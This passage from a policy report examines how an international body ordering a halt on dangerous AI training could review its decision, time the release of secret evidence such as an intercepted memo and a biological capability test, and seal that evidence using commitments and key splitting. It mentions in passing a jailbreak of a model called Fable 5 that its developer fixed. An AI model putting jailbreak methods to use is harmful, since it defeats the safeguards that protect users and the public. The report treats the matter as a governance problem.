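The government complains that the judges were "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley had partly anticipated this complaint, writing that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been at the table with them, and that he had a fuller record than they did.

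But Rouleau also had hindsight and a very full record, so hindsight alone can't explain why he and the judges disagreed. They differed mainly about the law. The judges read the definition of a security threat narrowly and expected the government to prove that the situation met it, while Rouleau gave ministers more room to interpret it. Two careful panels reviewing an AI halt could likewise agree on every fact about a model's biological abilities and still disagree about whether "real help" with a weapon includes saving an expert a few weeks.

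Rouleau recommended that the government give the next commission a full statement of the factual and legal basis for the emergency, including the justice minister's view of whether it was lawful. He also wanted the law to require a written record of the decision. In Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*, the government agreed that both could help an inquiry but committed to neither. It rejected his proposal to consult future commissioners about their terms of reference, which it wanted to leave to "the Government of the day". Section 63 had not changed by March 2026.

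### WHO's unnamed advisers

In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza, known as swine flu, began spreading from North America. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every state, WHO's director-general decides, after taking advice from a committee of outside experts, whether an outbreak is an international emergency. Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared an emergency on 25 April. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, she declared a pandemic. This activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance.

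Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments were left with vaccine they did not need. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. Critics wanted to know who had advised Chan, but WHO would not name the committee's members until their work was over. It said it wanted to protect them from commercial and other outside pressure.

This reason for secrecy differs from protecting a source or keeping dangerous information out of circulation. The experts advising an AI treaty body would also have a good case for secrecy on these grounds, because companies with billions of dollars at stake would lobby them, and some of the experts might live under a government that opposed the halt.

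WHO's policy also kept outsiders from checking the members for conflicts of interest. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers, and that WHO had not published those ties. The same month, a Council of Europe report by the British MP Paul Flynn criticised WHO's lack of transparency and said the handling of the pandemic had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear.

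WHO released the names in August 2010, after Chan had declared the pandemic over. Several members had declared links to drug companies, such as consultancy work or research funding, but WHO had not considered these links serious enough to exclude them. More people might have accepted that judgment if WHO had published the same list fourteen months earlier.

### What Fineberg's committee concluded

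The health regulations already required a first review, by 2012, of how they were working. In January 2010, WHO's members asked for that review to be held early and to cover the response to the pandemic as well. Chan appointed the reviewers, who chose Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, as their chair. They started work that April, before the pandemic had officially ended, and reported in May 2011.

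The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. That finding is somewhat weakened by the committee's lack of power to compel drug companies or governments to hand over their records. But the committee also had a good argument based on timing. WHO delayed declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, and it would probably have acted sooner if its aim had been to sell vaccine.

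Fineberg's committee criticized the secrecy more strongly. WHO usually names its expert advisers after a meeting that may last only a day, and the committee thought this unsuitable for a group that would serve for many months. Whatever WHO's motive, withholding the names had made people suspect it had something to hide. WHO named the members of its emergency committees in later crises, including Ebola and COVID-19. An AI treaty body could name its experts from the start and still keep what each one said confidential.

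The committee also criticised WHO's alert phases for measuring how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. Chan's declaration was therefore correct under WHO's criteria, yet many people felt misled because they took "pandemic" to mean something much deadlier. An AI model could likewise cross a treaty's danger threshold without being very dangerous. If reviewers could ask only whether the treaty body had followed its rules, they would have to approve the resulting halt, so their mandate should also let them criticise the rules.

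Better evidence about the virus arrived after the committee had finished. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues, many of them at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, roughly fifteen times the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths. A review early enough to affect the renewal of an AI halt may likewise miss the best evidence and make the danger look smaller than it was.

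### The two reviews compared

| Feature | Canada's commission | WHO's review committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the reviewers | The government that declared the emergency | The director-general who declared the pandemic |
| What they could see | Classified files and Cabinet papers, but not the legal advice | WHO's internal documents, plus whatever governments and companies volunteered |
| Deadline | 360 days after the emergency ended | None for a particular emergency, though the treaty set a date for the first review of the regulations |
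| Standard | Whether Cabinet had reasonable grounds, a test Rouleau chose to apply | No single test; it examined how well the regulations and the response had worked |
| Effect of an adverse finding | None directly, though courts can strike down the declaration | None directly; member states can act on the recommendations |

Canada's advance rule worked best on timing. It guaranteed an inquiry and a prompt report without requiring a vote. It did much less for independence, since the government still chose the judge and the questions.

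### Choosing reviewers whom neither side can block

Letting the government pick its own reviewer was tolerable in Canada partly because independent courts could examine the same decision. A treaty body might not be subject to any court. If it appointed its own reviewers, governments that had opposed the halt would have little reason to believe them.

If the United States and China had to agree on each reviewer, either could prevent a review by rejecting every candidate. Something similar happened at the World Trade Organization, where the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body so that by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases.

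The members of an AI treaty could instead appoint a standing panel when the treaty takes effect, before anyone knows whose model or intelligence it will have to judge. If a seat stayed empty for more than a month or so, an outsider named in advance would choose someone to fill it. International arbitration already uses outside appointing authorities to do this. The members would also have to settle security clearances then, or a state could block a reviewer by never finishing the background check.

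### When a state withholds the evidence

Rouleau could read about 17,000 secret and top secret documents because one government held them and had decided to cooperate. International reviewers would need consent from several governments, and originator control could stop them from reading the most important item. In early 2021, an international WHO team in Wuhan asked for the raw data on 174 early COVID-19 patients, but Chinese officials provided only a summary, according to Dominic Dwyer, an Australian doctor on the team.

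International law does not automatically penalise a state for withholding evidence. When Britain withheld naval orders from the International Court of Justice in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the judges declined to draw a conclusion against it. Drafters of an AI treaty who wanted a penalty would have to write one in.

The right penalty for withholding evidence from the reviewers depends on who benefits from the refusal. Suppose the state that intercepted the memo in the hypothetical halt won't show it to them. The reviewers could judge the halt as if the memo did not exist, so the state would have to choose between protecting its source and using the memo to defend the halt. But if a state wanted to end the halt and was hiding test results from its own laboratory, ignoring the missing results would reward it. In that case, the reviewers should be able to report the refusal and leave the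 finding of danger in place until the state cooperates.

Legal advice should be easier to obtain, because a memo explaining why the treaty's danger line covers a particular model need not identify an informant or describe how to make a weapon. The treaty could require the body to write down its interpretation on the day of the order and publish it, with any sensitive facts removed. Reviewers would then have the kind of legal explanation that Rouleau was not given.

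### When the clock starts

Canada's review deadlines run from the end of the emergency. This worked for an emergency of nine days, but members could renew an AI halt every year, so a review that had to wait for the halt to end might never begin. The deadline should instead run from the date the halt is ordered.

A review as long as Rouleau's, which took 298 days, would just fit before a renewal vote at twelve months. But he had the power to summon witnesses, and he dealt mostly with institutions in one country. Reviewers who had to negotiate with several governments would probably take longer, and a state that disliked the likely verdict could delay them by sending its documents late. A fixed publication date would make this tactic less useful, especially if the reviewers could list the documents they had requested but not received.

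### A test that reviewers don't have to invent

Rouleau had to choose his own test, which is partly why he and the courts disagreed. A treaty could set the questions in advance: whether the treaty body had reasonable grounds on the evidence it held when it decided, whether its public account matched that evidence, and whether the secrecy was necessary. Fineberg's committee accepted WHO's decision but condemned the way it had handled the names, and reviewers of AI decisions should also be able to reach a mixed verdict.

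The treaty should also settle who has to prove what. Governments that had agreed to the halt would probably accept reviewers who gave the treaty body some benefit of the doubt, as Rouleau did with Cabinet. Governments that had received no briefing would presumably prefer the Canadian judges' approach, under which the decision-maker has to justify its decision. That preference is reasonable, since they can't examine the evidence themselves.

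### What an adverse finding would change

Reviewers' recommendations can wait a long time when nobody has to act on them. Fineberg's committee proposed a $100 million emergency fund, but WHO's members did not create one until 2015, after Ebola had killed about 11,000 people in West Africa.

At the other extreme, a treaty could end the halt automatically if reviewers found it unjustified. This would let a small panel restart dangerous training by mistake, and states would fight much harder over who sat on it. Canada gives a comparable power to its parliamentary committee on secret orders, but that committee's members belong to a single parliament that can answer to voters for the result.

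A more modest rule would require the council to consider the reviewers' report and vote again within thirty days of an adverse finding. Even this would be risky if continuing the halt required consensus, because the United States or China could end it by vetoing its continuation after one unfavourable report. The treaty could reduce the risk by keeping the halt in force, at least until its original term ended, unless both countries voted to lift it.

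Member states could still ignore the review's findings or leave the treaty, as the United States left WHO in January 2026. If the council did nothing after reviewers found a halt unjustified, a government that wanted to resume training would have a defensible reason to leave.

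## When could evidence of dangerous AI capabilities be published?

The risk of exposing a source and the risk of spreading hazardous information change differently over time, so no single release date would suit both the intercepted memo and the biological test in the hypothetical halt. The treaty body could publish much more if it split the evidence into parts and tied the release of each part to its own date or event. It could publish some parts on the day of the order and others in time for the vote on renewal.

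### When a source no longer needs protection

In 1943 American codebreakers began working on Soviet intelligence telegrams, in a project later named Venona. By about 1949 Moscow had learned of it from its spies, including Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer. The US government did not publish the telegrams until 1995. Secrecy still had some use until then, because Moscow did not know exactly which messages the Americans had read. But for over forty years the Soviet government knew more about the project than the American public did.

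The treaty should therefore set ten years as the deadline for opening the intercepted memo, and allow it to be opened sooner. If the laboratory discovered the interception after six months and changed its systems, most of the reason for hiding the memo would disappear. But ten years could also be too soon if the agency was still using the same method against other laboratories.

### Nuclear secrets that never expire

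Restricted Data is the American legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. The twenty-five-year rule does not apply to documents that contain it, which are "never automatically declassified" according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*. Instead, the Department of Energy must review its lists of what is secret at least every five years and release whatever no longer needs protection.

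Under the criteria for secrecy in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from publication. The criteria do not mention the information's age. Officials presume that a detailed weapon design is secret, even if the weapon has left service, and that the date, place and approximate size of every American nuclear test can be public. In 1993 the Energy Department disclosed 204 tests it had kept secret, some for thirty years, without releasing the designs of the bombs.

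A treaty body could divide its biological test in the same way. It could also copy the rule that officials must not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The American system is weaker on enforcement, because the Energy Department decides the final appeal against its own refusals.

Restricted Data remains classified even after it leaks, and people with access to it are not allowed to confirm whether a leaked document is accurate. This makes sense for a bomb design, because a weapon-maker could use the confirmation to choose between several published versions. The same rule would be awkward in a dispute over an AI halt. If someone leaked a supposed transcript of the biological test, the treaty body could not say whether it was genuine, and governments that opposed the halt could interpret it however they liked.

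Hazardous evidence also needs its own label from the start. Until 2010, American documents about other countries' nuclear programmes had no marking to show that they were exempt from automatic declassification. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the government introduced a label to prevent accidental release. Officials can also move the nuclear secrets into a separate addendum so that the rest of a document can be public. If the treaty body's testers put hazardous details in an addendum when they wrote their report, nobody would have to separate them from the rest years later.

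### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads between people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

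In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals remove key details (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The NIH, the US health research agency that had funded the work, explained that the details could have helped someone repeat the experiments to do harm (NIH 2012). The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but they agreed to cooperate. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

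The government never found a way to do this. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no good international system existed for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to run one. American and Dutch export rules for sensitive information were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

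The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board said new information in the papers had changed its "risk-benefit calculation". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

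The two votes were less than four months apart, and the virus had become no safer in that time. The board had learned more about the experiments and had found that partial secrecy was impractical. It is hard to say which mattered more. If the impracticality of secrecy did, the board may have accepted a risk that it would have avoided if there had been a system for sharing the details.

A treaty body should therefore decide before any halt how vaccine developers and other vetted scientists could see a hazardous test. It should also review any decision to withhold evidence within months of making it, because first impressions of a danger can be wrong. But publication is permanent. Six members of a well-informed board still objected to publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and nobody could have recalled it if they had been right.

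### Software flaws and the ninety-day deadline

People who find a security flaw normally tell the company that makes the software and keep the details private while the company writes a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for such flaws, gives companies ninety days. If a company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another thirty days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. If the company misses the deadline, the team normally publishes the details then. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

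The threat of publication seems to work. By mid-2019, companies had met Project Zero's deadlines for fixing about 96% of the flaws it reported. An important reason is that a company cannot veto publication, whereas a state with originator control can.

A deadline makes sense for software because the company can fix the flaw, and because attackers may find it themselves while the company delays. The jailbreak of Fable 5 fits this pattern quite well, since Anthropic had a fix within three weeks. A recipe for a pathogen does not fit, because publishing it after ninety days would not produce a vaccine, and no company could send everyone an update. AI models that anyone can download are in between, since the developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

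AI has strained the system by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. In 2025, volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used video program, complained after Google's AI system Big Sleep reported a flaw in code for playing the videos in a 1995 computer game. They thought a company as rich as Google should send a fix or money along with its deadline. Anthropic also sets a ninety-day deadline for flaws that its models find, and allows up to forty-five more days before it publishes the technical details. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. It withheld the details of those flaws but published codes that would let it prove later what it had found.

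If fixes fall this far behind, the finder has to choose between publishing a way to attack software that people still use and letting the deadline slip. Companies have less reason to hurry if deadlines often slip. The extra weeks after a fix are also becoming riskier, because an attacker with a capable AI model can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

A treaty body that promised to publish its biological test once a countermeasure existed could face the same problem if nobody was developing one. The treaty should specify who is responsible for developing the countermeasure and who pays for it. Otherwise the test could stay secret forever without anyone having decided that it should.

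### How fast would evidence about an AI model age?

Suppose the treaty body's testers spent $1 million running the model to get their dangerous result. Other people would soon be able to get a similar result for much less. Across five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The $1 million result would then cost:

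| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*, upper figure) | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, lower figure) | $200,000 | $40,000 |

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the initial rate lasted, the $1 million result would cost about $13,000 after a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

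These figures are only a rough guide to a biological danger. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the figures measure the cost of running a model, not training one. Much of the fall in cost comes from new models, and a halt would stop developers from training the largest of them. Costs would still fall during a halt, though probably more slowly, because developers could improve their training data and methods on smaller models.

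As costs fall and other models can do the same thing, the capability is no longer much of a secret, and the treaty body gains little by hiding that it found it. This could happen quickly, since the best models that run on an ordinary home graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones on several general measures, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But falling costs also make misuse cheaper. Few criminals could spend $1 million on an attempt to make a weapon, but many more could spend $5,900, and a transcript showing which prompts worked would be useful to all of them.

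Over time, the case for publishing that the capability exists gets stronger, but the case for publishing the transcript may get weaker. The transcript becomes harmless only when it would give an attacker no extra help. Anthropic tried to show something like this for Fable 5 by running the same tasks on weaker models. A treaty body could ask its testers to repeat that kind of comparison every year or two, using the models publicly available at the time.

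### Releasing the evidence in layers

The treaty body could release five parts of the evidence separately: the fact that it exists, its type, the test method, the scores and the content. Project Zero has done something similar since July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw, it announces which company and product are affected and when the ninety-day deadline ends, but gives no technical details. Under a comparable rule in American nuclear law, if the energy secretary declares private research to be Restricted Data, the department must announce the decision publicly but can leave out every detail.

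Outsiders could judge a lot about the biological test if they knew how many people took part, how much training those people had, whether a comparison group worked without the model, and what result would have counted as a pass. The treaty body could publish all this and still withhold the prompts. It would have to be more careful with the tasks, since a list of them might show which steps in making a weapon are the hardest.

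Scores can also reveal dangerous information. The treaty body might safely announce that novices completed 60% of the tasks with the model's help and 20% without it, but a separate score for each task would show an attacker where the model helps most.

Releases that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. For this reason, American nuclear rules let officials classify a combination of facts even if none of them is secret on its own. Whoever approves each layer of the evidence for an AI halt should therefore read it alongside everything already published, including leaks.

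### What California requires when companies redact

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, uses a simple form of layered release. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer may remove passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

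Readers can learn from the description what kind of information is missing, and a later investigator can check the stored copy. A treaty could borrow both rules, but it would have to go further on timing, because SB 53 never requires the developer to publish the missing passages and lets it delete its copy after five years. In the invented halt, the developer could delete its copy halfway to the memo's opening date. The treaty body should keep the complete file until it has opened every part, and then for as long as companies can still bring claims.

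SB 53 also lets the developer decide what to redact. This is a bigger weakness in an international halt, where the treaty body would be redacting evidence about its own decision. It would be better for the standing panel of reviewers to make the redactions, since its members could read the whole file and would not be defending a decision of their own.

### A schedule for the invented halt

For a halt that comes up for renewal after twelve months, a workable schedule might be:

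| Part of the evidence | Intercepted memo | Biological test |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Day of the order | Day of the order |
| Its type | Day of the order, as intelligence from a member state | Day of the order, with the names of the model and the testers |
| Method | Last of all, when no agency still uses this way of intercepting messages | Month three, without the prompts |
| Scores | Month nine: how confident analysts are in the memo, and whether other evidence supports it | Month nine, as overall results |
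| Content | A summary in month nine if many people had read the memo; the full text at ten years, or sooner if the laboratory learns of the interception | When a defence is in use or the same information is easy to get elsewhere |

The memo's contents may be harmless long before it is safe to explain how the state got them, whereas the method of the biological test is safe to describe long before the test's content is.

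Waiting until month nine to publish the scores gives the testers time to repeat the test and the developer time to respond. It also leaves outside scientists three months to find mistakes before the vote. The reviewers would report in month eleven and could say whether the published scores matched the secret ones.

Everything due in the first nine months should be published automatically unless both the United States and China vote to delay it, and only an outsider should be able to extend the memo's ten-year period. The content of the biological test, however, should stay secret until the standing panel finds that one of the conditions for release has been met. The panel could check every two years and publish its decision with reasons. This would keep some evidence secret for a very long time, perhaps permanently, but a mistaken release could help someone cause an epidemic.

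### Why the dates have to fit the renewal vote

If the treaty held the scores back for eighteen months, members would vote in month twelve before the public had seen them. The scores would be public by the next vote, in month twenty-four, but the treaty body might by then be relying on a new test from month twelve, whose scores would stay secret until month thirty. If each renewal relied on a new test, the public would see the evidence for each decision only after members had replaced that decision. Any delay longer than the twelve-month renewal period would have this effect. A delay of eleven months would be little better, because nobody would have time to check the results before the vote.

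The vote on renewal matters because temporary halts often last longer than planned. During the bird flu dispute, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments for sixty days but, according to Epstein, ended the pause after a year. In October 2014 the US government paused funding, pending a new policy, for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017.

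A longer term would leave more room to delay publication. Lennart Finke's paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend that time working out when members could safely relax the limits. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. On this timetable, scores published in the fourth year would still be useful, but the full memo would open too late, three years after the extension ran out.

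Finke is mainly concerned with a limit on computing power, which does not depend on a finding about any one model. Members renewing a capability-triggered halt would need the evidence even more, because they would have to ask whether the original finding was still true. He warns that a clear condition can still be hard to prove with evidence that every government trusts. He also expects companies and other interested groups to lobby hardest when an agreement comes up for extension. A group with access to the secret file could leak a helpful fragment just before the vote. The leak would be less effective if everyone had already had the scores for three months.

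A state might also leave before the term ends. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest known construction of a large AI data centre took. Nuclear arms treaties with similar clauses require the departing state to say which events led it to leave. If the reason was secret evidence that a rival was cheating, the other members would have four months to decide whether to believe it and whether to resume training themselves. A schedule that ran only from the date of the halt would not help them, so the treaty should require the departing state to show its evidence to the reviewers on the day it gives notice, and the reviewers to publish their assessment within two months.

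## How can sealed evidence be protected from alteration, loss and permanent closure?

A schedule for releasing evidence is of little use if somebody has altered the file, lost part of it or made it impossible to open. Cryptography exposes alteration well and can make permanent closure less likely. Preventing loss depends mostly on someone keeping the right evidence early enough. Nobody did this for a suspected reactor in Syria, or when the United States set a cryptography standard.

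### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Within seven weeks, Syria had removed much of the equipment and buried the rest, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). American officials waited until April 2008 to show international inspectors the intelligence that the building was an almost finished nuclear reactor.

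Syria let the inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this unlikely given the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite particles were too small for anyone to tell whether the graphite had been pure enough for a reactor.

The inspectors therefore relied heavily on commercial satellite pictures from 2001 to 2007, images that two member states had taken just after the bombing, and the layout of the site's pumps, which could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board endorsed the finding "notwithstanding the loss of information", in a resolution that the IAEA (2011) made public that June. The inspectors could not assess three other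 sites that the intelligence had linked to the reactor. In 2025 the agency reported finding processed uranium in samples from one of them.

The intelligence photographs survived, but the building was destroyed, so storing the intelligence more securely would not have helped. In an AI halt, the model is the equivalent of the building, and a laboratory that learned it was under suspicion could delete or retrain the model within hours. The treaty body should therefore secure a copy of the model before announcing the halt.

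### The unexplained seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign and encrypt data. Anyone free to choose the numbers in such an equation might choose ones with a hidden weakness. To prevent this, the designers derived part of each equation by scrambling a 20-byte number called a "seed". But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and in theory it could have tried many until one produced a weak curve. This suspicion was not absurd, since the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

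Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the usual story that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, the colleague who wrote the code had forgotten the details, and nobody could find any archives.

In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers worked out that the NIST elliptic curve seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own program. One proposed way of planting a weakness required a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA had freely chosen when to start the generator, it would have had only about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from, so Valsorda considers that method ruled out. Roughly half the seeds the procedure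 accepts never appeared in the standard, and nobody yet knows why.

Most specialists had always trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged wider confidence in sound cryptography. A one-line note from 1997 could have prevented much of it. The answer also came to light partly by luck, because two years contain only about 63 million seconds and a computer can try every starting time. If the NSA had used a better generator, the origin of the seeds might never have been known. A treaty body should therefore seal a record of how it chose its test questions and pass mark, as well as the results.

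### How a commitment works

A cryptographic commitment is a short code published while a document stays secret. People can later use it to prove that the document existed on the date of publication and has not changed since. The code is made with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make two files with the same code.

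The formula is c = H(r, m), where m is the file, r is a long random number, H is the hash function and c is the code. For the file on an AI halt, the steps would be:

1. The treaty body completes the file m and generates r.
2. It computes c and publishes it, keeping m and r secret.
3. On the opening date, it publishes m and r.
4. Anyone can compute H(r, m) and check that the result is c.

A toy version can be worked out on a pocket calculator. Suppose the file contains only a test score, m = 60, and the random number is r = 4817. Joining them gives 481760, whose square is 232,092,697,600, and the middle four digits are the code, c = 9269. If the treaty body later claimed that the score had been 61, the same steps would give 9366, and everyone would see the mismatch. This toy function has only 10,000 possible codes, so the body could soon find another r that made 61 fit. SHA-256, a widely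 used real function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, which makes such a search impractical.

The random number, r, prevents outsiders from guessing what the file contains. Without it, an outsider who knew that the file held a score between 0 and 100 could compute all 101 codes and see which one matched. Keeping r secret also prevents anyone who obtains a leaked transcript of the biological test from confirming that it is genuine by checking it against the published code. The treaty body should therefore store r separately from the file.

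It should also make a separate code, with its own random number, for each part of the evidence. If a single code covered everything, the public could not check the scores in month nine without the memo and the transcript.

The code proves a date only if the treaty body cannot change the record it appears in, so a web page the body controls is a poor choice. From the 1990s, the American company Surety printed codes for its customers' documents in the *New York Times* every week. Anyone who wanted to backdate a document would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. A treaty body could send its codes to every member government and several newspapers on the day of the order.

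### Anthropic's codes for software flaws

Anthropic published commitments, in the form of codes, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) printed fifteen of them, for flaws and methods of attack, and promised to replace each with the underlying document by the end of the disclosure period. They also conceded that a code proves nothing about a file's contents, which "could be empty".

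The following month Anthropic opened a public ledger, which contained 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts with only a code and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after telling the maintainers, and names the software only when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the original record and recompute its code.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each code, and they do not include a random number. Leaving it out is probably safe for these records, because each includes a technical description that would be very hard to guess word for word, but it would be unsafe for a treaty body's short, standardised test form.

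The dates are a bigger weakness. The ledger gives a "date committed" for each entry, but Anthropic says this date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. An outsider can be sure only that a code existed by the day someone else saved a copy of the page.

Anthropic has also been slow to update the ledger. In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten flaws had passed the company's ninety-day deadline without appearing. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security company that has criticized the project, and he acknowledges that Anthropic's policy allows extensions. The first update after May came around the start of September. Garrity (2026) writes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that even then, the ledger's reveal dates did not match the dates the details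 appeared.

By November Anthropic had withdrawn 419 entries and marked more than 1,600 as duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This can happen for innocent reasons, such as two reports of the same flaw, but a dishonest treaty body could abuse withdrawal. It could commit to two assessments, one that the model is dangerous and one that it is safe, then open whichever turned out to be right and withdraw the other. Anthropic never removes a code from its ledger, so outsiders can at least count the unopened ones. A treaty should copy that rule and require the treaty body to explain every unopened code to the reviewers.

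### Splitting the key among seven states

A commitment does not stop anyone from losing the file or refusing to open it. To guard against both, the treaty body could encrypt the file, give every member a copy, and divide the key so that no member could open the file alone.

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. For example, the key might be the number 12, which any two of three states should be able to recover. The treaty body draws a line that starts at height 12 and rises by 5 at each step, and gives each state one of the heights at the first three steps (17, 22 and 27). Any two of these points determine the line and its starting height, but one point does not, because countless lines pass through it. To require five of seven shares, the treaty body would use a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use remainders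 after division by a large prime number, so that even the holders of four shares can learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

The choice of threshold decides who can force the file open and who can block it:

| Shares needed | Fewest states that can open the file | Fewest states that can block it | Shares that can be lost safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
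| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Under a five-of-seven rule, the United States and China together could not block the opening, but either could do so with two allies. The other five states could open the file against both countries' wishes as early as the first day, because the mathematics does not prevent early opening. An intelligence service that knew this would probably keep its best material out of the file. If two states lost their shares, each of the remaining five would have a veto.

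In 2010, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, adopted an arrangement in which any five of seven holders could together recover a backup of the key that secures the internet's address system. The holders came from seven countries, including the United States and China. One of them, Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021, so evidence sealed for ten years would also need a procedure for replacing holders.

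In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, could not reveal the result of its own election because the system needed all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. The society held the vote again and reduced the requirement to two keys out of three. A treaty body should practise unsealing a dummy file every year and issue new key shares while enough of the old ones still work.

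### Why a 35-year puzzle lasted twenty years

A time-lock puzzle hides a key behind a long calculation. Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner described the idea in 1996. Each step of the calculation needs the result of the one before, so dividing the work among many computers doesn't make it faster.

In a small version of the puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it five times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the answer is 4. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can use this to work out that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every thirty powers. Five squarings give 2³², which therefore has the same remainder as 2², or 4. For a real puzzle, the setter multiplies two enormous prime numbers that nobody else can recover from the product.

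In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings, for the 35th anniversary of a computer science laboratory at MIT. He expected it to take thirty-five years, even if the solver bought a faster computer every year. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary home computer for about three and a half years. A second team, using specialised chips, was due to finish the following month after two months of computing.

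Rivest had set the right number of steps but underestimated how fast each one would become. He had allowed for chips to get about 65 times faster by 2034, but improvements in hardware and software together exceeded that speedup by 2019. When the computation started also mattered more than how long ago the puzzle was published, since Fabrot began more than fifteen years after MIT published it.

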